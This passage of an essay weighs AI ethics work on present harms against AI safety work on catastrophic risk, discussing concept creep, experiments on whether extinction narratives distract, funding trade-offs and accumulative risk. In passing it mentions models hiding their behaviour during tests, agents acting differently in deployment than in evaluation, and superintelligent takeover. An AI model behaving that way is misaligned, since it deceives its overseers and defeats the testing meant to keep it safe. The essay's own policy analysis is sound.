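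Gebru and Torres also argue, without relying on history, that engineers can't properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can list the conditions in which it must work. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test. Some people who fear catastrophe want something similar. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, as Yudkowsky does, though for different reasons.

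### Reasons to keep the fields separate

Extinction would kill marginalised people too. About half of the 80 million expected deaths would be women, so someone who cared only about women's safety would still have a reason to prevent it. Smaller catastrophes would probably affect some groups more than others. In the first year of Covid-19, Black and Hispanic Americans died at much higher rates than white Americans of the same age. Research on AI-assisted biological weapons protects marginalised people even when it never mentions them, but it would protect them better if researchers also studied who would get treatment last.

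Catastrophic risks also need different methods. An auditor can compare how often a face-recognition program misidentifies different groups, because it has already made many mistakes. Human extinction has no past cases to study, so researchers have to look for warning signs, such as a model that hides its behaviour during tests, and they may not get a second chance if they miss one. Specialists in detecting deception by a model and specialists in employment discrimination won't necessarily understand each other's field.

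In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) examine what happens when the word "safety" covers more and more harms. They borrow the term "concept creep" from psychology, where "bullying", for example, once referred to playground aggression and now also covers the behaviour of adults at work. In traditional safety engineering, a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. By that definition, people who apply "safety" to systemic injustice have stretched the word, and so have people who apply it to human extinction through loss of control.

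So neither side can claim the word "safety" on the grounds that it used it first. The traditional definition also doesn't exclude injuries because the people injured are marginalised. An algorithm that denies sick Black patients extra care damages their health, so it is unsafe under that definition, though a biased loan decision may not be.

Fearnley and Habli see benefits in a wider definition, such as a fuller picture of how risks interact, but they also describe drawbacks. After the 2023 summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking America's workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination and job losses as well as injuries. If one body is responsible for everything, it is hard to identify what it has failed to do. Companies could also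 present improvements in a model's general abilities as progress on safety.

Some advocates of work on present harms are wary of joining AI safety for a different reason. When Vice President Kamala Harris said in November 2023 that safety included threats to "our most vulnerable populations", many critics applauded. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) objected that her speech still tied policy to the goal of "safe AI". This worry is serious because a system can be safe and still be unwelcome. A face-recognition program that never made a mistake would pass a safety audit, but it could help a government track everyone at a protest.

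Harding and Kirk-Giannini would judge each project by how much harm it prevents, whichever tradition it comes from. This is a sensible rule for a funder who can estimate that amount for each of the projects being compared. When one estimate is as uncertain as the effect of research on extinction risk, the rule gives no clear ranking, and the funder may choose based on their own assumptions.

### Do stories about catastrophe distract people?

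Many critics say that talk of extinction takes attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Swoboda and colleagues set out the steps of this argument. It begins with four supposed effects of talking about extinction:

- investors put more money into AI because it seems powerful;
- technology executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves;
- companies steer public discussion towards the future;
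- politicians write laws about future systems.

The next assumption in the argument is that these effects leave less attention for present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for most of the steps. For instance, investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, but ChatGPT's success explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. They also argue that people can pay attention to both kinds of harm.

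Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how these narratives affect the public in three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, for a total of 10,800 people. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

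The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed people's ratings.

| What people rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
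| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The researchers adjusted their results for the large number of hypotheses they tested. Reading about extinction made people more worried about it and, if anything, also made them think AI more capable of immediate harm. In June, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

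The drop of 0.42 points in May is the only real sign of distraction. It just missed statistical significance after correction and did not recur in June. The published figures imply a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4 for the June result, so the headlines may have lowered people's ratings, but probably not by much.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that hearing about catastrophe makes people stop caring about present harms. But participants read the headlines once and answered straight away, which may not resemble years of news coverage. The published ratings also group bias with other immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses. Concern about bias could have fallen while concern about misinformation rose, leaving the combined rating unchanged.

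### Public concern, money and laws

People can rate themselves as very worried about every AI risk, but money spent on one risk can't be spent on another. If a foundation has £10 million for AI research and gives £8 million to work on loss of control, at most £2 million remains for work on discrimination, however much its staff care about both. A legislature's time is limited in the same way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's results, which don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

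Good evidence on funding is scarce. Swoboda and colleagues rely mainly on a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that internet searches about AI ethics had held steady or grown as fear of extinction spread, and that AI ethics organisations were still receiving money. His analysis covers only the start of the AI boom. One of Swoboda's co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about catastrophic risks, though that doesn't make the evidence wrong.

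Steady funding for ethics also can't rule out distraction. Suppose ethics and catastrophic safety each receive £10 million a year, and five years later ethics receives £20 million and safety £90 million. Funding for ethics has doubled, but its share has fallen from 50% to 18%. Whether safety took money from ethics depends on what donors would have done otherwise. Ethics lost nothing if the extra £80 million came from people who would never have funded research on discrimination, but it lost £20 million a year if a quarter of that money would have gone to ethics.

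The legal record is mixed. Swoboda and colleagues mention that in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. A year later he signed SB 53, which covers catastrophic risks, and California's rules against discriminatory hiring software took effect at about the same time. At least in California, legislators and regulators managed to address both discrimination and catastrophic risks.

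Britain's experience is more worrying. Fearnley and Habli quote an official description of the AI Safety Institute's work that included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias. An official body had clearly dropped a harm to marginalised groups while keeping the most extreme risks. But the government justified the change by citing national security and crime, so fear of extinction may have had little to do with it. Security officials can draw attention away from ethics researchers as easily as people worried about superintelligence can.

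Researchers could get better evidence by recording every AI grant a set of funders made, starting before 2023, and comparing the funders that took up catastrophic risk with those that didn't. If the first group cut its grants for work on discrimination more than the second did, this would support the charge of distraction much better than a survey could.

### Present harms that add up to a catastrophe

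Some writers argue that AI safety doesn't have to choose between present harms and catastrophic risks, because present harms could themselves lead to a catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how existing AI systems could make other threats to humanity worse, for example by damaging politics. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) develops this idea into a theory. On the *decisive* view, AI causes a catastrophe in one sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. On the *accumulative* view, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until something triggers a collapse from which it can't recover.

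For example, suppose a society's ability to withstand shocks starts at 100 points. AI-related disruptions remove 5 points a year and repairs restore 3, so after 30 years 40 points are left. A shock of 50 points, which the society could have survived at the start, would now destroy it. If repairs had restored 5 points a year, it would have survived. On this account, protecting courts, elections and trust in evidence is as much a part of preventing extinction as controlling AI agents.

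Kasirzadeh illustrates the theory with an imagined world in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into homes through networked appliances, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. The scenario explains how a collapse could happen, but it is not evidence of how likely one is. Nobody knows how much disruption a society can absorb, and the points in the example above don't correspond to anything researchers could measure.

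The theory also gives safety researchers more reason to protect some marginalised people than others. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm could contribute to a catastrophe. Mass unemployment might, but a program that misidentifies a few hundred Black women probably wouldn't. Societies have maintained slavery for centuries without collapsing. A safety researcher who cared about injustice only when it threatened civilisation would ignore many of the worst cases. The accumulative view is therefore a good reason to study some present harms within AI safety, but the reason to study the others has to be that they matter in themselves.

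### Shared tools and separate budgets

Researchers in both fields could share methods without agreeing on priorities. Most AI safety papers rely on automatic measurements of models. By contrast, among the 77 papers Silva and Oduro found that name Black communities, 21% used data from participants, 19% used evidence from deployed systems and 14% used audits. Evidence from deployed systems would also help people who study loss of control, because an AI agent may behave differently in a real company than in a test.

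Incident reporting is perhaps the easiest method to share. In the example of the model that misses heart attacks, women might make up 40% of callers with heart attacks but 55% of the reported mistakes. With 20 reports, chance alone would produce at least 11 women about 13% of the time, so nobody could be sure of a pattern. With 200 reports, the chance of at least 110 women is less than one in 10,000. A regulator that pooled reports from many hospitals could therefore find a fault that no single hospital would notice. It would need to record who was harmed and check whether women were more likely to report mistakes. The same system could collect near misses involving AI agents, which Kroll and colleagues would also want organisations to study.

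Community groups could supply some of the reports. Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society described such groups as a notable omission from much work on AI safety in its summary of a November 2023 workshop for safety and ethics researchers, but left their role open. Collecting reports of incidents would be a natural role for them, provided that someone pays them to do it.

Another compromise is to keep the fields separate and fund both fairly. Brennan describes how large effective altruist funders already divide their money between projects that mainly help people alive today and projects that mainly help future generations, because they expect the best opportunities in any one area to run out. But the money for people alive today may go to malaria nets instead of research on biased algorithms, so dividing funds this way does not guarantee support for AI ethics.

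Nobody has a formula for dividing funding fairly between the two fields. Equal budgets would be arbitrary, and a split based on expected deaths would give almost everything to catastrophic risks because of an estimate nobody can check. A government could instead guarantee each field enough for its basic work, such as running audits or testing new models for dangerous capabilities, and let projects compete for the rest. It would also have to deal with harms that neither field considers its responsibility. When the AI Security Institute stopped focusing on bias, for example, the government could have named and funded another body to take over that work.
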